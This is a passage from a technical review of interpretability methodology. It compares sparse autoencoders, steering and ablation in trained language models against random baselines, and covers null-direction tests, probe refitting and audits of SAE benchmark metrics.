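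Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and only the third is present, with strength 5. The input is then (−5, −5). A matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) turns the three directions into (1, 3), (2, −1) and (−3, −2), and the input into (−15, −10). This is 5 times the new third direction, so one feature still describes it completely. The same is true whether W is trained or random, as long as the new directions remain distinct enough for an SAE to tell them apart.

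Text is an extremely sparse input. Before the first layer, each position in Pythia holds one of about 50,000 token embeddings, which amounts to a single active feature, even if the embeddings are random. The residual stream helps preserve this feature because each layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing what is there. This helps explain why latents for single tokens appear in every layer of a random transformer.

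The argument is exact only for matrix multiplication, but networks also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues tested these with artificial data that mixed 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. For the same explained variance, SAEs described the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise. After both had passed through a small random network with a ReLU, most of the difference disappeared, and both outputs were fairly sparse. Word vectors trained on real text, and the noise matched to them, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. These results support the idea that random layers create sparse structure of their own.

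Structure that a network creates out of noise could explain good reconstruction but not good descriptions, because it would have no stable connection to words. Latents that captured it would score about 0.5 on fuzzing, as in the noise control. Higher scores are possible only if token identity survives in the network, so preservation is the more likely explanation for the fuzzing scores.

The noise control also provides some evidence against amplification. SAE reconstruction errors on the control's activations tended to increase in deeper layers, whereas they should decrease if layers made noise sparser. However, the control used trained weights, and random weights may behave differently. Feeding noise to a re-randomized Pythia would test this directly. Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters more.

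### One-layer models and board games

Bricken and colleagues had already tested an untrained baseline in 2023. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Human raters preferred the latents from the trained model, but the median automated score, a correlation like the one OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons, was higher for the shuffled model.

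The researchers then separated out the single-token latents, those whose strongest token was the same in all 20 of their top excerpts. The shuffled model had more of these, and they were very easy to score. Among the remaining latents, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model did about as badly as single neurons. The automated score therefore distinguished the two models only after this split, similar to the later entropy result for Pythia.

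In another test, a language model used a latent's description to guess which next tokens the latent makes more likely. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. The shuffled model was almost certain to fail this test because random weights connect its latents to its output. The human raters also gave points for sensible effects on the output, so part of the trained model's lead in their ratings was built into the scoring too.

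Board games allow a test that is hard to pass by recognising single tokens. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The models receive only a list of moves, so they have to infer which pieces are on which squares. The researchers trained SAEs on activations after the sixth of eight layers, both in these models and in copies with random weights.

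They scored the SAEs on coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they found the latent that best detects each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores across facts. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that indicate some fact with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they assumed a fact was true whenever one of its latents fired, and measured the F1 of the resulting board.

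| Test | SAE on the random model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These gaps are far larger than any in the Pythia description scores, probably because the facts depend on many moves. The move "Nf3" puts a knight on f3, but whether the knight is still there twenty moves later depends on the moves played since. A latent tied to one token can't represent that. In Othello, a single move can change the colour of discs all over the board.

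The comparison does not include a linear probe on the random models. The work on untrained sentence encoders showed that random networks can retain much information about earlier tokens, so a probe might recover part of the board. SAEs find board facts in trained models and hardly any in random ones, but without a probe it is unclear how much of this difference is due to random models having less information about the board and how much to their representing it in a form that SAEs do not recover.

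### Whether the autoencoder has failed

In the January 2025 version, Heap and colleagues argued that a technique for understanding what a model has learned to compute should distinguish trained models from random ones. SAEs did not always do so, which suggested to them that SAEs offer limited insight into learned computation. In the 2026 version, they fault the metrics instead. They write that high average scores do not prove that meaningful features exist, but that their result does not mean SAEs on trained models miss such features.

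The later position is easier to defend, because an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations sparsely and accurately, whether or not the network that produced them has learned anything. A random transformer does respond differently to "vegetables" than to other words. So when an SAE on layer 24 of a fully re-randomized Pythia has a latent for "vegetables", with an entropy of 0 and a fuzzing score of 0.960, it describes that network correctly.

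Mistakes are more likely to come from the description. Another latent from a fully re-randomized model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. Anyone who read only that description would think the network had a concept of authority, which it could not have learned with random embeddings and random weights. The latent shows only that the network can distinguish one token from another.

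This defence is limited because researchers rarely train SAEs just to summarise activations. They usually want to know what a model has learned, and a correct latent may be useless for this. In the law example, a latent that fires on every "court" would correctly describe a trained Pythia, but an untrained Pythia would probably have one too. A latent that also fired on "plaintiff", "statute" and a contract dispute told in everyday words would be much better evidence of learning. If both latents score 0.95, the average score does not reflect this difference.

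## Steering and ablation against random directions

Descriptions and probes show what a unit responds to, but the network may not use it. Interventions test use more directly. In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the activations while the network runs and measures how the output changes:

h′ = h + c v

Here v has length one and c sets the strength. In ablation, the researcher removes whatever the activation contains along v:

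h′ = h − (h·v) v

If a network uses a direction to represent legal subject matter, adding that direction to the activations should make a story about a picnic drift towards contracts and courts, and removing it should make legal questions harder to answer. The baseline repeats the intervention with random directions. For steering, researchers usually give the random directions the same norm as the learned one.

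### Why a random push is not neutral

A random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, so one might expect it to do nothing. Let s be the behaviour being measured, such as the share of legal words in the output. For a small push along a random direction r,

s(h + c r) ≈ s(h) + c (g·r) + c² q(r)

where g is the gradient of s, which points in the direction in which s rises fastest, and q(r) describes how the response curves. The middle term reverses when r is replaced by −r. Since r and −r are equally likely, it averages zero over many random directions. It is also small. In 5,120 dimensions, its standard deviation is 1/72 of the effect of an equally long push along g.

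The last term is the same for r and −r, so averaging over random directions does not cancel it. If many random directions shift a behaviour the same way on average, the shift must come from the disturbance itself rather than anything the directions represent.

Steering often requires a large change to the activations. In the story experiment described below, it worked reliably only at 16 or 32 times the standard deviation of the activations along the learned direction. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, and the text may become repetitive or incoherent. This degradation can look like successful steering. For example, if the score counts biased answers, a model that no longer answers may appear less biased.

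### A bias score that any push lowers

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce four families of bias, including anchoring on irrelevant numbers and relying on social stereotypes, in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. For each family, they gave the models prompts that encouraged or discouraged the bias, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as the bias direction. They then subtracted this direction from the activations during new tasks and measured the share of biased answers.

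As a control, they drew 100 random directions of the same length and tested each on 50 examples per family. The table shows the change in the share of biased answers. The random column is the average over the 100 directions.

| Bias family and model | Learned direction | Random directions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, Llama | −0.121 | −0.111 | 0.63 |
| Judgment, Qwen | −0.120 | −0.123 | 0.87 |
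| Information processing, Llama | −0.116 | −0.087 | 0.19 |
| Information processing, Qwen | −0.117 | −0.100 | 0.45 |
| Social, Llama | −0.118 | −0.100 | 0.37 |
| Social, Qwen | −0.119 | −0.114 | 0.84 |
| Response, Llama | −0.130 | −0.145 | 0.51 |
| Response, Qwen | −0.120 | −0.122 | 0.94 |

Averaged over the table's eight rows, random directions achieved 94% of the learned directions' effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is consistent with general disruption, but they also call the learned advantage "systematic and unidirectional". The table contradicts this, since the random directions did better in three rows.

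The p-values come from a two-sample t-test, which is poorly suited here because it compares the averages of two samples, and each row has only one learned direction to compare with the 100 random ones. Ranking the learned direction among the random ones, as in a permutation test, would have avoided this problem. The t-test could also have missed a moderate advantage. In the third row, a gap of 0.029 with a p-value of 0.19 implies a standard error of about 0.022, so the gap would need to exceed about 0.043, over a third of the learned effect, to be significant at 0.05. The learned directions may therefore have a small advantage, but most of the reduction did not depend on the choice of direction.

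Other results in the study also point to disruption. Directions learned for one bias family worked almost as well on the other families (0.13) as on their own (0.14). In an early sweep, accuracy on ten simple questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to zero at strengths of 1 or more, and the random comparison used a strength of 1.5.

### Steering both ways in stories

Steering along −v as well as v is a simple check for disruption. Half the difference between the two effects is the part that reverses with the sign, and half their sum is the part that does not.

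Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers for such a check in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained probes on a model's activations to predict the kind of event that would come next in a story the model was writing. They steered along the direction of a probe for social events, such as a new alliance or a quarrel. A second language model, given no information about the steering, labelled the events in each finished story, and the score was the average share of events that were social. The main experiment used 100 stories per condition from OLMo-3.1-32B, and a pilot used 30 per condition from Gemma-4-31B. Steering strengths are in standard deviations along the probe direction, and effects are in percentage points relative to no steering.

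| Model and strength | Along v | Along −v | Reverses with the sign | Does not reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | 20.7 | −3.6 |
| OLMo, 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | 29.4 | −3.3 |
| Gemma, 8 | −11.7 | −13.9 | 1.1 | −12.8 |
| Gemma, 16 | −23.7 | −23.7 | 0.0 | −23.7 |

Most of the effect reverses in OLMo, as it should if the direction controls social events, but almost none of it reverses in Gemma. At strength 16, every steered Gemma story was incoherent and contained no events, so each scored zero. A researcher who steered Gemma only along −v might have reported a successful reduction in social events.

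Jung and colleagues also steered with a random vector perpendicular to v and of the same length. In OLMo at strength 16, this lowered the score by 6.58 points (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 11.16). Compared with this random steering, steering along v raised the score by 23.7 points and steering along −v lowered it by 17.8. If the effect of random steering is a fair measure of disruption, comparing with no steering understates the increase and overstates the decrease.

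That is uncertain because they used only one random direction. The 100 stories estimate this direction's effect fairly precisely, but they don't show how much the effect varies across random directions. With B = 1, the p-value for whether the probe direction beats random directions in general cannot fall below 1/2. They also did not steer along −r, so the 6.58 points could partly come from some concept that r happened to point towards.

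Norm matching would not have revealed the failure in Gemma. Random pushes of the same length left all of its stories coherent, while pushes along v and −v made them incoherent. The probe direction would have looked far more effective than the random one only because it disrupted the stories more.

### Languages and a default to English

Output language gives a much clearer result. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran a principal component analysis on a model's activations for parallel sentences in two languages and kept the component that best separated the languages. The score was the share of Chinese characters in the output. These are the results for one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B at a strength of 5:

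| Prompts and steering | Language direction | Random direction of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts, steered towards Chinese | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Chinese prompts, steered towards English | 0.001 | 0.866 |

Without steering, the model wrote almost no Chinese on the English prompts, and the share of Chinese was 0.890 on the Chinese prompts. Steering along random directions barely changed the language compared with this baseline. In some larger Qwen models, however, random directions caused substantial drift from Chinese to English, though less than the language direction did.

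These models may fall back to English when disrupted. Removing the language direction in the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B reduced the share of Chinese from 0.890 to 0.176, which Srivastav interprets as a fallback to English. Steering towards English was easier in every model the study compared. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of attempts across layers and strengths produced mostly English without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% for Chinese. Some of those English successes may be due to the fallback. Switching from English to Chinese is stronger evidence for the direction's effect, because disruption alone seems to push the models towards English.

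Even then, the score does not measure the quality of the text. When Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B strongly towards Chinese on 200 school science questions, every response contained Chinese reasoning but none gave a valid answer. Moderate steering produced Chinese reasoning in 98% of responses and lowered accuracy from 92% to 80.5%.

### Random directions with a learned strength

In the experiments so far, the researcher fixed the strength in advance. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let it depend on the activation:

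h′ = h + (a·h + b) v

For each layer, training fits the vector a and the constant b while v stays fixed. The training data are ten prompts paired with the desired responses. The researchers tested this on eleven tasks, such as solving problems step by step or translating without an instruction to do so, in four models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They compared directions from trained probes with random directions and with the first neuron (here an entry of the residual stream) of every layer. The averages over all tasks and models are:

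| Direction | Fixed strength | Strength that adapts to context |
|---|---|---|
| From a trained probe | 66% | 79% |
| Random | 29% | 62% |
| First neuron | 25% | 61% |

With adaptive strength, random directions performed nearly as well as probe directions did with fixed strength. They were competitive with the probe directions on six of the eleven tasks, including step-by-step reasoning and translation.

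A random direction can work here because much of the learning happens in a, the adaptive strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries, training fits about 131,000 numbers for a. These can be used to detect when the output needs to change and to increase, decrease or reverse the push accordingly. The push only has to affect something that later layers respond to. Good steering with an adaptive strength is therefore weak evidence that v represents the task. The remaining 17-point gap between learned and random directions is better evidence, because the strength could adapt equally in both cases.

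Hsu and colleagues also used the directions as concept monitors. They projected the activation of a prompt's last token onto each direction and fitted a classifier to that single number. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was 95% for probe directions and 67% for random directions. At the best layer for each task, probe directions averaged 99% and random directions 91%.

A typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions would, by the formula used for the law example, reach 67% only if the class averages lay about 70 standard deviations apart. The task prompts may be that easy to separate, since some differ in an explicit request, such as for C++ code instead of Python. In that case, an accuracy of 91% at the best layer would be little evidence about the direction. Directions learned by LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods, were only slightly better than random ones for monitoring concepts (94%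 at the best layer for LoRA), although they worked well for steering.

### Equal disruption instead of equal length

The Gemma pilot showed that pushes of the same length can do very different amounts of damage. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* addressed a similar problem. Researchers in this line of work push an activation along a direction and use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities change. Earlier tests had found that an SAE's reconstruction errors changed GPT-2's predictions far more than isotropic random steps of the same length, which made the errors seem unusually harmful.

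Isotropic steps spread evenly over all dimensions, including many in which activations hardly vary and to which later layers may respond weakly. These steps therefore disturbed the model too little for a fair comparison. The improved baseline uses mixtures of random vectors that have the same mean and covariance as real activations. Compared with these, the reconstruction errors no longer looked abnormal.

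Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, go further and match the disruption itself. They adjust the length of every push, learned or random, until it causes a KL divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour being tested. For small pushes,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀF v

where F is a matrix (the Fisher information) that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. If vᵀF v is four times as large for the learned direction as for a random one, the learned push has to be half as long. The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts, so two pushes could still disrupt other text by different amounts.

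### Three null families

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong). They collected 128 pairs of texts that differ in this behaviour. The learned direction is the average difference between the two activations in each pair, scaled to length one. They measured its effect as the change in how strongly the model prefers one of two given answers.

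They compared it with three null families of 320 directions each, which preserve more and more of how the learned direction arose:

- **Isotropic:** v = z/‖z‖, with standard normal entries in z. This preserves only the length.
- **Principal subspace:** v = U a/‖U a‖, where the columns of U are the eight directions along which activations vary most, and a contains eight standard normal draws.
- **Sign-randomised:** v = (1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This uses the same pairs as the learned direction but randomly swaps the two texts within each pair.

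The learned direction had an effect of 4.23. The p-values in the table include a correction for testing three families, and the last two columns describe each family's cosine with the learned direction.

| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat the learned one | p-value | SD of cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
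| Principal subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.338 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.577 | 25% |

Luo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01 before the experiment. The learned direction passed against the first two families and failed against the third, though it would have passed against all three with a threshold of 0.05. It failed against every family under a stricter criterion, which also required the effect to hold up on the prompts where steering worked worst. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often that criterion would detect a real effect, so this failure is hard to interpret.

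The isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the learned effect. Effects that reverse with the sign of the direction cancel in this average, so it measures disruption. Subtracting it from the learned effect would be wrong, because steering along −v changed the score by −3.90, which means that 4.07 of the learned effect reverses with the sign and only 0.17 does not. Equal KL divergence on neutral prompts evidently did not make the sign-independent effects on this behaviour equal.

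### How alignment hides a real effect

All four sign-randomised directions that beat the learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it, so these intended controls were close copies of it. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

Two difference vectors are enough to show how it happens. Suppose that d₁ = (3, 1) and d₂ = (3, −1), and that the behaviour depends only on the first coordinate. The average difference is (3, 0), so the learned direction is (1, 0), which is exactly right. Random signs give four equally likely results:

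| Signs | Average | Scaled to length one | Cosine with the learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| + − | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| − + | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 |
| − − | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |

A quarter of the null directions are identical to the learned one, so the p-value will be about 0.25 however strong the effect is.

Adding more pairs does not solve the problem. With 64 copies of each vector, random signs mostly cancel, and the first coordinate of the average is typically about 0.27 instead of 3. Shuffling has destroyed the agreement between pairs, as intended. But the second coordinate also shrinks, to about 0.09, so the average can still align closely with the learned direction when scaled back to full strength. About 31% of the null directions would still have a cosine above 0.9 with the learned one.

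In general, the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the learned direction and rms is the root mean square over pairs. The number of pairs cancels out. In the example, A is 3/√10 = 0.95. For Qwen3-14B it was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so the sycophancy experiment was not a special case.

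The sign-randomised test remains valid if swapping the texts within a pair makes no difference under the null hypothesis. It does not produce too many false positives, but it can easily miss real effects. Pfau and colleagues used shuffled labels for image concepts, which gave similar protection against false positives. Any test that rescales vectors trained on shuffled data could also easily miss real effects. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines between the null directions and the learned one, which requires no further runs of the model.

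Using equal numbers of plus and minus signs would reduce the alignment, and in the example would eliminate it because the first coordinates would cancel. Luo and colleagues used balanced signs in a later experiment, where a direction for continuing English text in French beat all three families in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With balanced signs, however, the usual guarantee for the p-value no longer holds exactly, because the learned direction has only plus signs and could never occur among the balanced draws.

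Null directions more closely aligned with the learned direction also tended to steer better. Among all 960, those with a cosine near 0.3 had 73% of the learned effect on average, and those near 0.7 had 91%. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is about 21 standard deviations from zero, so an isotropic baseline will practically never include such a direction. Beating that baseline shows that v is much better than an arbitrary direction, but many quite different directions may work nearly as well.

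It also does not show what the direction does. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the correct answer's score when the user was wrong, and in three it lowered that score when the user was right. The direction seems to have made the models contradict the user whether or not the user was right.

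### Refitting the probe after ablation

Ablation raises a different matching problem because a random direction contains, on average, only 1/d of a d-dimensional activation's squared length. Removing it therefore has little effect. A learned direction may contain much more, and removing it may do more damage for that reason alone, so Jiang's *Refit the Probe* (2026) also removed random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe direction. These removals eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance, so the amount of variation removed does not fully explain the larger drops from removing probe directions.

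Jiang's main objection is that ablating the probe's direction may not remove the information the probe found. Researchers often treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the network needs that information, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't, but both conclusions assume that the information is gone. Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no answer y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablation leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the network also reads the first coordinate, its accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If it reads the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it may depend on y completely.

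Jiang tested this on small networks that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones (parity), how deeply brackets were nested, or the result of a series of permutations. After removing the probe direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the ablation reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third, but the new probe had perfect accuracy.

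A better test of necessity removes directions until no linear probe can find the information. The researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another to the remainder and continues until accuracy reaches chance. The control removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that a four-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations lost:

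| Task | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | Full removal (96 to 100 directions) | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Parity | 52% | 0% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Permutations | 49% | 0.4% | 97% | 4% |

On parity and permutations, removing a single direction lowered each network's performance by at most 4.9%, which would have suggested that the networks hardly used the information. Removing the subspace showed that they did rely on it. The bracket results show why the random subspace is needed as a baseline. Removing 100 of 128 dimensions does great damage whichever ones they are, so the comparison at 32 dimensions is more informative.

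Removing even these subspaces did not always erase all the information. After 100 directions had been removed, a new probe still identified bracket depth correctly 31% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. In larger pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before the procedure hit its limit of 256 directions. Information could also survive in a form that linear probes cannot read.

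In one small network based on Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, a parity probe trained after 23 directions were removed was only 51.4% accurate, almost exactly chance, but the network still solved the task as well as before. This shows that the linearly readable information was gone from that layer and that the network did not need it there. Removing a single direction without effect would have been ambiguous, because other directions might still have carried the information.

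## What a win or a tie allows one to conclude

Comparing the scores of learned and random units is not enough, without further premises, to show that a network uses a feature or that an SAE learned nothing about the network. Researchers often draw the first conclusion when the learned units score higher, and the second when the two score about the same.

To get from a tie to "nothing was learned", one has to assume that:

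- the metric would have detected the structure if the SAE had learned it;
- the random baseline contains none of that structure;
- the random units match the learned ones in every other respect;
- the test had enough data to reveal any difference that matters.

To get from a win to "the network uses this feature", one has to assume that:

- random units are the strongest rival;
- the score reflects more than the statistics of the input;
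- no different dictionary would do equally well;
- the network's own computation depends on the unit.

If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the comparison is no longer a good reason to believe it.

### Metrics that miss the difference

Explained variance can hide a large difference between two dictionaries. In some language models, a few very large activation entries put nearly all the variance along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. By the same arithmetic, a dictionary that left 50% of that remaining variance unexplained would still score 99.94%, so the two would look tied.

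Chanin checked six metrics from SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, in an audit published in May 2026. Two of them measure the effect of removing latents:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe for profession, trained on texts in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the resulting bias disappears after removing the latents most associated with gender.
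- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession. It measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions.

As controls, Chanin made two damaged versions of an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder columns, so each latent fired as before but wrote another latent's direction. The other had random weights and a threshold set to match the original's average sparsity. The table shows averages over three runs.

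| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on more datasets (sae-probes), five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

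The first three metrics depend only on when latents fire, so they cannot detect the shuffled decoder, and a tie on them is no evidence that an SAE's decoder learned nothing. The random SAE scored lower on all six metrics, but the TPP result is weak evidence because the trained SAE's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.029. Chanin calls the random SAE's probing scores a "no-information floor", which is misleading because random projections keep much of the information in the activations.

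A metric should also score a perfect dictionary above imperfect ones. Chanin tested this on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, using 35 trained SAEs and an "oracle" whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features. The oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. If a perfect dictionary can score below trained SAEs on a test, then an SAE's tie with a random baseline on that test is poor evidence that the SAE has failed.

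Chanin also ranked the trained SAEs by how closely their decoder columns matched the true features, and compared this ranking with each metric's. For sparse probing on combinations of features, the rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the number of latents. For TPP with ten latents it was −0.03. For SCR it was 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500. With 500 latents, then, SAEs that matched the true features more closely tended to score worse on SCR.

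However, two SAEs of very different quality can tie near 100% on sparse probing. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and tested them throughout training. SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell as training continued, and SCR scores with ten latents fell for two of the four SAEs. On such a metric, a barely trained SAE could match a fully trained one because training lowered the score.

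### Baselines that share the structure or differ in other ways

A "random" baseline can contain the structure being tested. The soft-frozen decoders of Korznikov and colleagues could turn up to 37 degrees towards a feature, and sign-randomised steering directions can be nearly the same as the learned one. A tie with either baseline may mean that the learned and baseline directions both have the structure.

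Poor matching can make random units appear far better than learned ones. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the SAE latents whose estimated effect on the model's output exceeded a fixed threshold. The trained SAE had 328. Replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040 because the SAE was no longer sparse. Nearly all of its roughly 16,000 latents now fired, and each wrote a direction that the decoder had learned.

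A poorly matched baseline can also exaggerate a win. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary of 131,072 units. On biomedical matching tasks, the SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. Both dictionaries had about 128 active units on average, but the random one had a median of 50, and 11% of its units never fired on a calibration sample. This happened because all the random units shared one threshold, whereas each SAE latent has its own. Chanin's random SAE also used one threshold, so part of its deficit may have the same cause.

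### Ties that are only noise

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of these scores, the scores of two SAEs with one run each have to differ by more than about 3.93 s to be significantly different at the 5% level. This threshold is 0.016 for auto-interpretability and 0.083 for TPP with 50 latents. The trained SAE's average TPP score is only 0.094, so a random SAE could score close to zero without the difference being significant. With five runs per SAE, the TPP threshold would fall to about 0.03.

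Repeating the test does not remove random variation from training. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including single-latent sparse probing, a different variant won with each seed.

Auto-interpretability scores have further sources of noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then rescored the same latents while changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means a latent always gets the same score. Each cell lists Pythia first.

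| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores depend heavily on which excerpts are drawn and hardly at all on how the description is worded. For both metrics, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Some change in rankings between collections of text is legitimate, since a latent for legal terms may be useless on computer code, but simulation rankings also disagreed between two general collections of web text.

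Average scores are much more stable than scores for single latents. Suppose the latents' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.07 and each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. The intraclass correlation is then 0.18, as low as for detection on Pythia, but the average over 200 latents has a standard error of only 0.012. A low intraclass correlation therefore undermines claims about individual latents more than comparisons between whole dictionaries.

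Comparisons between trained and random SAEs still need identical procedures. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection of texts. The four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design, which accounted for at most 11%. If a researcher takes the trained SAE's score from one paper and the random baseline's from another, the difference may come from the procedures instead of the SAEs. When the procedure is the same, the difference can be clear, as when Chanin's trained and random SAEs differed by 0.096.

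### Stronger rivals than random units

A latent can beat every random direction and still add nothing to a simple probe. In the law example with class averages 10 standard deviations apart, a latent with a cosine of 0.5 to the ideal direction would be 99.4% accurate, compared with 67% for the best random direction.

But a researcher with labelled texts needs no SAE. Subtracting the average activation of the non-legal texts from that of the legal ones gives a direction directly. With n labelled texts, half of them legal, sampling error adds a random vector with a squared length of about 4d/n. The cosine with the ideal direction is therefore about

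10 / √(100 + 4d/n)

For d = 2,304, this gives:

| Labelled texts | Cosine with the ideal direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42 | 98.3% |
| 31 | 0.50 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 0.72 | 99.98% |

The latent is the better classifier only when there are fewer than about 31 labelled texts. It cannot contain information that the activation lacks, because the SAE computes it from the activation. It may have an advantage because the SAE has already found a useful direction from unlabelled text, which should help most when labels are few or unreliable.

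*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results.

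These results do not show that the latents are meaningless. A latent that detects legal texts with 99.4% accuracy is far from arbitrary, and unlike a probe, it can draw attention to a concept nobody had collected labels for. However, a researcher who already has the labels and wants an accurate classifier gains little from knowing that the latent beat random directions.

The same gap between beating random and being useful appears in steering. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) examines AION-1, a model that estimates properties of galaxies from survey data. The model relies heavily on a mask marking where objects lie, and its estimates collapse when the mask is in the wrong place. The researchers tried to restore them by adding directions of equal length to the activations:

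| Direction | Share of the readout recovered |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| Fifteen SAEs | 26.0% to 74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference between average activations | 64.3% |
| Principal components | 68.1% to 73.4% |

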